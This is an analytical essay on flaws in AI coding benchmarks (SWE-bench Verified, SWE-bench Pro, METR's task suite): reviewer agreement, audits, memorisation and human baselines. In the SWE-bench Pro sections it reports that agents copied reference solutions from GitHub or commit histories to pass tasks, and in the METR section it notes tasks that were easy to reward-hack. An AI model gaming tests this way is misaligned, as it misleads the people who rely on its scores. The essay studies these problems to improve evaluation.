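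Long tasks may really be faulty more often, since a bigger change involves more decisions that the issue might not mention. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reuses OpenAI's labels, reports figures that fit this explanation. Among tasks where all three reviewers agreed about whether there was a severe problem, the reference solution averaged 78 changed lines when they faulted the tests and 14 when they accepted them. But a long pull request also gives a reviewer more to misunderstand or object to, and the labels alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from the reviewers.

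### Keeping the most severe of three labels

For each question, OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels, so a single reviewer could remove a task. It reasoned that reviewers easily miss problems and that the problems can be ambiguous.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 15% of sound tasks, independently of the others. A sound task survives only if all three accept it, which happens 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The rule therefore discards 39% of sound tasks. If each reviewer catches 60% of faulty tasks, all three miss a fault 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). With the same invented error rates, other rules give quite different results:

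| Rule | Sound tasks discarded | Faulty tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 15% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 6% | 35% |
| Most severe of three | 39% | 6% |

At these error rates, OpenAI would have removed 68.3% of the sample if 54% of the tasks were faulty. It would have discarded about 300 sound tasks and kept about 60 faulty ones, which would make up 11% of the remaining tasks. A majority vote would have kept nearly twice as many tasks, but 31% of them would have been faulty.

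OpenAI made this trade-off knowingly. It calls the filtering "likely to be overzealous" but says it gives high confidence that the remaining tasks are feasible. This choice is sensible when there are plenty of candidate tasks and the wrongly discarded ones resemble those that stay. It does more harm if reviewers wrongly discard mainly long tasks, because the benchmark then contains too few of the tasks that best distinguish between strong agents.

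The 6% figure holds only if reviewers miss faults independently. Suppose that one fault in ten can't be found just by reading the task, and that each reviewer catches two thirds of the others. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but 13% of faulty tasks get past all of them, and adding reviewers could never bring that below 10%. Some faults did get through, and two AI models that Aggarwal and Hu used as judges flagged 23% of the final 500 tasks for tests that go beyond the issue.

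Combining labels differently can keep many more tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended the approach to seven other programming languages, following OpenAI's guidelines. Two people labelled each task, then cross-reviewed their answers and agreed on one final label. This kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, or 66%, about twice OpenAI's share. The tasks and exact criteria also differed, so the rule for combining labels may explain only part of the gap.

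### How often the reviewers disagreed

The individual labels OpenAI published show that many removals depended on one or two reviewers. At least one reviewer flagged the issue text in about 650 tasks and the tests in about 1,040. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that all three reviewers flagged the issue text in 61 tasks and the tests in 321, after a clean-up that removed only 34 tasks with unanimous labels. So the flag was unanimous in roughly one in ten of the tasks with flagged text and three in ten of those with flagged tests.

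Oliva and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Alpha for OpenAI's labels was 0.41 for the tests and 0.21 or 0.24 for the issue text, depending on the passage. The usual minimum for reliable labels is about 0.67.

Alpha can make the reviewers look more divided than they were. The counts of unanimous tasks imply that any two reviewers agreed about 77% of the time on whether the issue text had a severe problem, and about 72% of the time on whether the tests did. Alpha is still lower for the text because reviewers accepted most issues, so they would often have agreed by chance.

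Assuming that Oliva and colleagues calculated alpha from the same division between minor and severe labels, these figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a majority vote. Two or more reviewers would have flagged the text in 12% to 14% of tasks, compared with 38.3% under OpenAI's rule. They would have flagged the tests in about 38% of tasks, compared with 61.1% under OpenAI's rule.

Agreement remained low even after training when Oliva and colleagues tried the rubric themselves. Their seven reviewers were software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels and discussing difficult cases, then labelled 840 similar tasks over seven weeks, with two people per task. Weekly agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue text and from about zero to 0.39 for the tests. The researchers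 conclude that judging whether an issue is clear and its tests are adequate is inherently subjective.

The reviewers' limited knowledge of the projects probably contributed too. They agreed least about tests in a week when they worked on a project they did not know well, and agreed more when they labelled tasks from one they had already discussed in depth. Someone attempting a task has to learn at least the relevant part of the code, while a reviewer can label the task without doing so.

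Two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, show how difficult the judgments can be. In one, programmers must deprecate a feature called length_is, and the tests check for the exact text of the warning. The reviewers faulted those tests because the issue does not give the wording. In the other, programmers must provide readable error messages for when someone mistypes a command. The reviewers accepted the tests for this task, although they also check for an exact message that is not in the issue.

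*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* treats the second verdict as a mistake. Its clean-up removed 148 tasks from the labels about tests, either for this kind of error or because the two people checking them could not agree. But the reviewers may have been right about this Django task. The message comes from argparse, Python's standard command-line parser, so a programmer who restored the normal error handling would probably get the required wording without guessing. Writing the fix and running the tests would settle the question faster than having two readers debate it.

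### Did the filter remove impossible tasks or hard ones?

After the filtering, the best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Both results used open-source scaffolds, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Scores have since risen, and the 30 best public submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied in November 2026 averaged about 75%.

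The increase does not by itself show that the discarded tasks were impossible, because scores also rise when a benchmark loses its hard tasks. Scores had already risen for this reason on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks. Lite leaves out issues with images, external links or fewer than 40 words, among others.

To separate the two explanations, OpenAI compared scores within four bands of estimated time: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Suppose an agent solves 30% of short tasks and 10% of long ones. Removing long tasks raises its overall score but leaves the 30% and 10% unchanged, while removing impossible tasks from both groups raises both figures. Average scores within the bands were almost the same on Lite as on the original benchmark, but higher on Verified. The increase was clearest in the two shortest bands,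 which contain the most tasks.

A rough calculation supports OpenAI's view that the mix of short and long tasks was not the main cause of GPT-4o's higher score on Verified. Long tasks fell from 22.2% of the original benchmark to 9% of Verified. This shift would have raised the score most if GPT-4o had solved no long tasks. Its 16% overall score on the original would then mean it solved 20.6% of the shorter tasks, and the new mix would have raised its score only to 18.7%. A larger share of very short tasks could have added something, but the comparison within bands also accounts for that.

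GPT-4o's scores also allow an estimate of its pass rate on the tasks OpenAI discarded. If the sample was typical of the whole benchmark, GPT-4o's 16% score means about 272 passes on the 1,699 sampled tasks. At 33.2%, the 539 tasks that passed review account for about 179 of these. That leaves about 93 passes on the 1,160 discarded tasks, a rate of 8%. The discarded tasks were evidently much harder to pass, but not all of them were impossible. Some passes may have come from lucky guesses or weak tests, and others from memory, since OpenAI notes that models have probably seen these public projects in training.

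The time bands are too broad to settle the question. A 20-minute task and a 55-minute task fall in the same band, so if reviewers tended to remove the longer tasks, scores within the band would rise even if the removed tasks were sound. The difference in the size of the reference solutions makes this plausible. The same reviewers also estimated the times and judged whether the tasks were faulty, so a confusing task might have received a misleading estimate as well as a flag. Only 45 tasks remained in the two longest bands, too few for a precise comparison.

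OpenAI's evidence shows that the filter did more than replace long tasks with short ones. The examples and the heavy overlap between the two kinds of flag suggest that it removed many tasks with real faults. It is unknown how many sound but difficult tasks it also removed. To measure this directly, skilled programmers could have attempted a random sample of the discarded tasks, and someone could have re-judged the solutions that failed.

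### Judging tasks without solving them

SWE-bench's website says human annotators checked that the 500 tasks are "solvable given the available information". The evidence for each task is a reference solution that passes the tests and three annotators who saw no severe problem when they read the task. The instructions asked annotators to imagine an engineer who gets only the issue and the code, writes a fix and submits it to the hidden tests. But annotators were not required to write a fix themselves or run any code.

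OpenAI expected a typical software engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks, so a perfect score is not a human baseline. It also said that the time estimates assume someone who is able to find the solution. A label of "under 15 minutes" is a guess, made from reading the issue, about how long a competent engineer would take. METR later paid contractors to attempt some of these issues and could compare the estimates with real times.

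Reading the tasks was still a reasonable way to start. At 27 minutes per review, three people could examine the scikit-learn task in under an hour and a half and see from the test that almost nobody could pass it. Someone attempting the task would have had to learn the code, write a fix, and then read the test anyway to explain why the fix failed.

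## The 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, and stopped recommending both. Its reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 Verified tasks they examined, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. People had already checked the tasks in both benchmarks before these audits. The audits also show that a model is a poor test subject for a public task, because a model that has memorised the solution can pass a task that no newcomer could.

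### Faults among the tasks o3 failed

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

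They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- **Overly strict tests** (35.5%, or 49 tasks) enforce details of the original fix. OpenAI's example is the Pylint task with its unstated function name.
- **Tests of unmentioned features** (18.8%, or 26 tasks) go beyond the description, as in the SymPy task. Models often made the one fix described there and then failed the tests for the other two.
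- **Other faults** affect the remaining 5.1%, or 7 tasks.

A programmer can sometimes fill a gap in the description by studying the nearby code, but that can also lead to the wrong answer. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task in which a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". The field already returns other invalid dates as the user typed them, and a fix that does the same stops the crash but fails the test.

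### From 138 tasks to the whole benchmark

If the reviewers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed, even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, and tests that reject correct work are one reason for such trouble.

These faults are concentrated in the tasks that submissions fail to solve. Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges rate all 500 tasks. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. If 5% of the 362 tasks outside OpenAI's audit have similar faults, that adds 18 flawed tasks, for a total of 100, or 20% of the benchmark. The judges' figure for the whole benchmark was 23%.

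These figures mostly miss low-coverage tests, because agents pass them and they rarely show up among failures. Aggarwal and Hu cite earlier work in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers accepted agents' code at a rate about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores, after adjusting for the original human fixes that maintainers also rejected. Maintainers can reject working code for other reasons, such as style, so weak tests may explain only part of that gap.

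OpenAI's lower bound is well above an earlier estimate from Epoch AI. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions of the time had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gives 10%.

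At a 35% rate, as Brand and Denain found, 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would be flawed, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is close to Brand and Denain's own upper estimate. The gap between 10% and 16% therefore comes much more from how often reviewers found a fault than from how many tasks each team considered suspect. Brand and Denain's standard was not lenient, since they counted a task as invalid when its issue mentioned negative hours but its tests also covered negative minutes. A likelier explanation for OpenAI's higher rate is that six or more reviewers per task notice faults that a smaller team overlooks, although they may also raise more false alarms.

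### When a model passes from memory

OpenAI first suspected memorisation when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests use a new Django parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. A programmer who didn't already know the name would have had little chance of choosing it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a reference to Django adding an edit_only parameter around version 4.1. The name appears in Django's public release notes, which were evidently in the model's training data.

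To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details, and a judge model rated how much each answer revealed. All three models could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the exact code change. GPT-5 had the reference solution and could have revealed it in its questions, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for this.

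*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measured how common such recall is. Models received a task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue, with no access to the code, the fix or the tests. Every model in the study showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and could recall parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure matters more for unfair tasks, because remembering which file changed doesn't help an agent pass tests that require a name the task never states.

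Memorisation makes a model's pass weak evidence that a task is fair, because the model may have learned the necessary details in training rather than from the task. In Aggarwal and Hu's results, the 30 best submissions solved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the probability that a task is flagged from 23% to about 10%. If flagged tasks were impossible, a pass would lower it to zero. It is unknown how many of the passes on flagged tasks came from memory. Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent may also have guessed the missing detail or inferred it from the code, and they suggest comparing models released at different times to separate recall from inference.

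Passes by several models are not fully independent evidence that a task is well specified, because the models have probably trained on much of the same public code. Developers who build a benchmark from public code should therefore have people attempt some of the tasks that models pass, as well as those that every model fails.

### How people clarified the tasks in SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues had designed it to be harder and less exposed to memorisation (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Some of the code is private code from start-ups. The rest has licences that require modified versions to be distributed on the same terms, which Deng and colleagues expected to discourage companies from training on it. They released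 731 of the tasks to the public.

The creators of SWE-bench Verified had discarded unclear tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the page of the company behind the newer benchmark, explains that experts rewrote them instead. For each task they drew on the project's issues, pull requests and commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes, and produced up to three texts:

- The **problem statement** describes what is wrong or missing, in the style of an ordinary issue.
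- The **requirements** list the behaviour that the hidden tests check, without saying how to write the code.
- The **interface**, included where needed, gives the names of functions and classes that the tests expect.

One task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, is to add Google Books as a backup source of information. The requirements name the function that must fetch the data, stage_from_google_books, and specify that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one result. Similar requirements would have fixed the Pylint task.

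People took part in two other steps. Engineers built a container for each project and adjusted it until the code and tests ran. Reviewers then read the tests and removed those that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. An automatic check ran the reference solution several times to catch tests whose results varied.

The added texts raised scores considerably. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with all three, but only 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent doesn't know what the tests require. That probably explains much of the drop, but a list of required behaviour also makes the work easier by telling the agent what to build. The result also seems to conflict with their statement that agents should be able to solve a task from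 the problem statement alone.

A rewritten task can remain underspecified if the writer overlooks a detail in the tests, or give the answer away if the writer copies too much from the reference solution. When Dan and colleagues later repaired the benchmark, they classified 141 tasks as having unstated requirements and 22 as leaking the solution. For example, one instruction told the agent which block of code to change inside a named function.

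Someone attempting the task from the finished text would have run into many of the missing details. The procedure Deng and colleagues describe doesn't include such an attempt, so "human-verified" again means reading the text and running a known answer.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's public tasks. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then checked these 286 tasks in two ways.

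In one check, OpenAI had AI agents examine each task several times in its own environment, where they could run tests, study the surrounding code and investigate why models had failed. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken in this check, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other check, five trained engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. Cases with disagreement or low confidence went to further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

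Both groups sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified instructions, low-coverage tests and misleading instructions. The engineers' choice of type overlapped with the agent review's in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on the type of fault, not on whether a task was broken. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. If this refers to the 200 tasks that the agent review had judged broken, the engineers confirmed all of them and added 49.

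The engineers' results differed most from the agent review's on low-coverage tests. The engineers most often chose this fault for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. It now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### How models reached 80.3%

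If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be 70%, but the top score is 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, so the explanation below is an inference from its numbers.

Many passes must have come from tasks that OpenAI calls broken. Even if the best model solved every other task, the remaining passes have to be somewhere:

| | Agent review | Engineers |
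|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with low-coverage tests as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest possible passes on the other broken tasks | 26 of 170 | 36 of 180 |

Low-coverage tests, the simplest explanation, can account for only part of the result because too few tasks have them. Even if the model passed every task with low-coverage tests, it must also have passed at least 15% to 20% of the tasks with other faults. The true share is probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task.

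Some of those passes may be luck, with an agent happening to make the same choice as the original programmer, which may be common when one choice is conventional. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four Verified tasks that human reviewers had accepted, with requirements such as an exact error message or a particular list order. Nearly all the best submissions passed them.

Memorised details are another possible source, although in February OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution. Agents may also have looked up the answer. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those tasks once they blocked access to the site. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is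 broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. It is unknown whether any copying contributed to the 80.3%.

SWE-bench Verified raises the same puzzle more strongly. In a Hacker News discussion, Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, said the top score was 93.9%, achieved by Anthropic. One reader replied that such a score was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. The audit judged 82 of the 500 tasks flawed, so the model must have passed at least 52 of them. Low-coverage tests can't explain many of these passes, because most of the 82 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions or check unmentioned features. Either the model often knew or guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers were too quick to call tasks flawed.

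Separate scores for the sound and the broken tasks would remove much of this guesswork. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish a second score on any cleaner subset, along with audit results, leakage checks and the hidden requirements that its tests assume.

### How far to trust the two audits

Both audits started from tasks already suspected of being faulty. OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro counts the 445 tasks that passed the filter as sound, although neither the agents nor the engineers examined them further. If 10% of them were broken, the total number of broken tasks would rise by 44 or 45, adding 6 percentage points to the estimate. Reviewing 50 or 100 randomly chosen tasks from this group would have shown how much the filter missed. Mixing them with the flagged tasks, without telling the engineers which were which,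 would also have shown how often the engineers find fault with unflagged tasks.

The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro saw the reference solution and the tests, so they may have been too lenient about vague instructions, like the 2024 reviewers. But a reviewer who checks the tests line by line against a list of fault types may treat every unstated detail as a fault, including those that almost any programmer would get right. When Aggarwal and Hu showed the reference solution to their AI judges, the verdict changed on 5 of 138 tasks, no more than when they repeated the evaluation unchanged, although the two judges agreed with each other more often. Human reviewers may react differently to seeing the solution.

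A more basic limitation is that the engineers in both audits reviewed tasks but did not attempt them. Aggarwal and Hu came closest to a practical test. They had an AI model loosen the disputed requirements in the tests of flagged Verified tasks, then reran 2,186 real solutions that had failed the original tests without breaking any existing feature, and 61% passed. Looser tests pass more solutions even when the original tests were fair, so for comparison they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. The difference supports the view that many flagged tests reject correct work, but it doesn't prove that any single solution is correct, because the solution may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks.

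OpenAI also has a stake in the audits, because it sells models that these benchmarks rank and benefits if people blame the tasks for its models' failures. It chose which Verified tasks to audit based on the failures of its own model, o3. However, OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits contradicted its earlier work or advice. The evidence of memorisation also casts doubt on the scores of its own GPT-5.2. A better reason to accept the general finding is that others with different interests have found similar problems.

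### Independent audits and the benchmark makers' response

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong advised against it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, which avoids the problem of starting from failures. The audit relied at least partly on analysis by Anthropic's Claude. It found that lenient tests were one of the main faults. For example, one task asks for a way to register on a website by invitation without an email address, but both of its tests supply one.

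Another example in the post shows how a reference solution can hide a fault in a task. The task, from the software project Flipt, requires an operator that checks whether a value is absent from a list. The original programmer implemented it backwards, and the project later corrected the mistake. The hidden test still requires the backwards result, so the reference solution passes and a correct one fails. Anyone who attempted the task competently would have exposed the error.

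Estimates for the full public set of SWE-bench Pro are fairly close, although they count different things:

| Audit | Tasks examined | What counted | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent review | 286 flagged by a filter | Broken for any of four reasons | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 | Broken for any of four reasons | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 | Tests that go beyond the instructions | 35% |
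| Dan and colleagues | All 731 | Unstated requirements, contradictions or insufficient tests | 26% |

A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had also audited the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Aggarwal and Hu could not measure their judges' error rate on SWE-bench Pro because they had no SWE-bench Pro tasks that they knew to be sound. The last row adds up the tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed for those three reasons. Some of these repairs were small clarifications to tasks that agents could already pass.

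VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. Datacurve published this while promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified instructions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (26%). It counted a task as underspecified if the instructions left out a requirement and most models that passed the official tests had skipped that requirement.

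Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News that SWE-bench Verified was now saturated, as all benchmarks eventually are, and pointed to newer ones. Other readers objected that this didn't address the charge that the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. For SWE-bench Pro, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI that included Da, one of its creators, released a repaired edition in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the public set.

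That figure is about twice OpenAI's estimate, but it doesn't mean two thirds of the tasks were unfair. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite. Running the whole suite had caused some tasks to exceed the time limit or run out of memory. None of OpenAI's four fault types covers such problems, which are easier to find by running a task than by reading it.

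Running agents on the tasks also exposed faults that reading had missed. Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent and a human auditor compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. They then ran four agent set-ups on every task and had a judge model examine the failures. This second check flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had not flagged. The researchers explain that some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. But 43 of the 200 tasks that either check flagged needed no change, so a rejected solution is also only a reason to look more closely at the task.

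Agents solved more tasks after the repairs. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions that Dan and colleagues examined, 18 had not been solved by any agent set-up they tried on the old version. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The best system solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark.

Dan and colleagues write that every task is solvable because at least one leading model has solved it. They acknowledge that the tasks are older than the models, and that their safeguards stop agents from looking up solutions but not from remembering them. The second engineers' successful attempts are better evidence for the repaired instructions.

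## METR's paid human attempts and what their recordings show

The audits of SWE-bench relied mostly on reading, whereas METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and records them working. People completed each task in the suite behind METR's 2025 time-horizon paper at least once. Even so, by January 2026 METR had removed or redefined 55 of those 170 tasks, about a third.

METR runs these attempts mainly to measure how long tasks take skilled people. It uses those times to rate an AI model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with 50% success. The attempts also test the tasks themselves, but some choices that make sense for timing make faults in the tasks easier to miss.

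### From a draft task to a measured time

Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, METR's collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 97 of them. In one, which takes about 9 minutes, the person or agent repairs faulty input files for a molecular simulation. In another, which takes about 8 hours, they make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. An HCAST task goes through these steps:

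1. The task's author has someone else run through it to catch ambiguous instructions, missing resources and accidental shortcuts. This is the quality-assurance run.
2. METR tries to match the task with a contractor who knows the field. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average.
3. The contractor makes a recorded attempt in the agents' environment, aiming for a target score and for the bonuses for success and speed.
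4. The task's own scorer judges the result. An attempt succeeds if it reaches the target score, which is also the threshold for agents.
5. METR sets aside failed attempts and those with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. It then takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors "generally" get the same instructions, tools and permissions as the agents. A success under these conditions is good evidence that a newcomer can do the task as given.

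An attempt can also show whether the instructions contain enough information, which a reader might misjudge. One HCAST task asks for a script that converts data from one format to another, but the person or agent has to infer the conversion rules from example files. A reviewer could reasonably worry that the examples leave some rules open. When contractors work out the rules and pass, in a little under an hour, they show that the examples are sufficient.

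### How many attempts succeeded

Contractors succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, or 62%. Kwa and colleagues also report 286 successes, but give two different totals, 454 and 558 attempts, both of which include RE-Bench, a small set of research problems. Those totals give success rates of 63% and 51%.

The successes gave 76 of the 97 HCAST tasks a measured time. METR estimated the other 21, partly from the times for similar tasks.

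People completed every task, but 21 tasks lack a successful baseline because METR counts an attempt as a baseline only if it meets the standard conditions. Many of the other completions came from METR staff or from runs that used a different method, so Kwa and colleagues left them out of the baseline figures.

That is the right choice for timing, but it means the evidence for the 21 tasks is weaker. A staff member may have heard the author explain the task, and a quality-assurance tester may have had help from an AI model.

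METR used a stricter filter for its shortest tasks, a set of single-step questions that take seconds to answer. In one, the person picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR employees answered each question three or four times, and the researchers dropped any that more than one person failed. This cut the set from 71 questions to 66.

Two experts failing such a simple question is a strong sign of bad wording, and the question is easy to replace. The same rule would have harmed HCAST much more. Contractors often failed its longer tasks, so METR would have lost many of the difficult tasks it needs to test strong models.

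### What a recording adds to a pass or a failure

A recording often shows why an attempt passed or failed, which a score doesn't, and the reason can change what the result implies about the task.

| What the recording shows | Usual score | What it means for the task |
|---|---|---|
| A program won't start or a file is missing | Fail, or a slow pass | The task is faulty if agents face the same problem |
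| The tester searches for a detail that the instructions omit | Either | The task may be underspecified, even if the tester guesses correctly |
| The scorer rejects work that satisfies the instructions | Fail | The scorer is faulty, or the instructions omit something it requires |
| The tester finds a way to score without doing the work | Pass | The task has a shortcut, and the pass doesn't show that the real job is possible |
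| The tester uses a forbidden AI tool | Pass | A solution probably exists, but the attempt isn't a valid baseline |
| The tester stops while making progress | Fail | The failure says little about the task |

METR records its testers to prevent cheating, which would be easy on some tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that METR labels each HCAST task by how much of it is public, and that some solutions are available online. A tester who copied one would get the same score as a tester who solved the task.

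In the recordings, people also sometimes gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. Kwa and colleagues report that "a substantial fraction" of human failures appeared to have causes that don't apply to AI models.

METR's payments probably contributed to this. A contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and starting a task with a better chance of a bonus. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for the models. They expected around eight hours, because METR paid for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about an hour and a half. They consider this figure artificially low because of the incentives.

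The same incentives discourage contractors from investigating faults. A contractor who suspects that the scorer is wrong earns no bonus for the time spent confirming it. Paying contractors for each confirmed fault they report would give them a reason to write down what went wrong before moving on.

METR staff annotated 50 recordings to see how contractors spent their time. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25% to 75% of that time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the tasks, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic.

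A long pause over the instructions may just be reading time, so reviewers can compare contractors to find unclear tasks. If several contractors struggle with the same task, its instructions probably need work, whereas a contractor who struggles to submit answers on every task is probably new to the platform.

### Diagnosing a failure from a log

Suppose the instructions for the log-file task require a script that "prints how many requests were errors", without mentioning a status code. The hidden tests still check for the number of requests with codes of 500 or higher, which is 212 for access.log. The following record of a contractor's attempt is invented.

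| Time | What the contractor does |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Reads the instructions and opens access.log. |
| 0:03 | Types "python" and gets the message "command not found". Tries "python3", which works. |
| 0:06 | Says aloud, "Do they count 404s as errors?" Looks for a README file or other notes and finds none. |
| 0:13 | Decides to count every code from 400 upwards, because the web standard describes all of these as errors. |
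| 0:21 | Runs the finished script, which prints 1,318. Counts the matching lines with a separate command and gets the same number. |
| 0:24 | Submits the script. The scorer returns 0. |
| 0:25 | Says, "Maybe they only wanted server errors," and moves on to another task. |

The score alone shows that a qualified person failed once, which makes it more likely that the task is impossible but doesn't show what went wrong.

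The recording supports the conclusion that the task is solvable but underspecified. The trouble with Python took three minutes and did not affect the result. At 0:06 the contractor noticed a gap in the instructions and looked for the answer in sensible places. The check at 0:21 shows that the script does what the contractor intended, so the scorer rejected a correct implementation of a reasonable reading of the instructions. Adding "with a status code of 500 or higher" to the instructions would fix this.

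If the contractor had chosen codes from 500 upwards at 0:13, the attempt would have passed, and the question at 0:06 would be the only sign of the problem. Reviewers who watch only failed attempts would miss it. If the contractor had worked in silence, every reviewer would miss it, so it helps to have testers think aloud.

A recording can also show that a failure has nothing to do with the task. If the contractor had left at 0:13 to take a phone call and never returned, the score would still be 0, but the failure would be no reason to change the instructions.

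### Faults that remained after people had completed the tasks

METR's revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, shows that this kind of checking can miss many problems. METR removed 15 tasks, redefined 40 and added 73, for a total of 228. It says it generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring functions had errors, or they were easy to "reward-hack" (an agent could get the score without doing the intended work).

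Many of these tasks had successful human attempts under standard conditions. Kwa and colleagues report that METR had measured human times for 148 tasks, so at most 22 of the original 170 lacked one. Even if METR removed or redefined all 22, the other 33 of the 55 affected tasks had measured times.

Confusing task descriptions can go uncorrected because METR needs only one successful attempt to measure how long a task takes. Suppose the instructions have two equally likely readings, the scorer accepts only one, and four contractors try the task. The chance that at least one of them passes is 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). METR would then calculate the task's length from the contractors who happened to choose the accepted reading. The failed attempts would look like ordinary human failures unless someone examined them closely.

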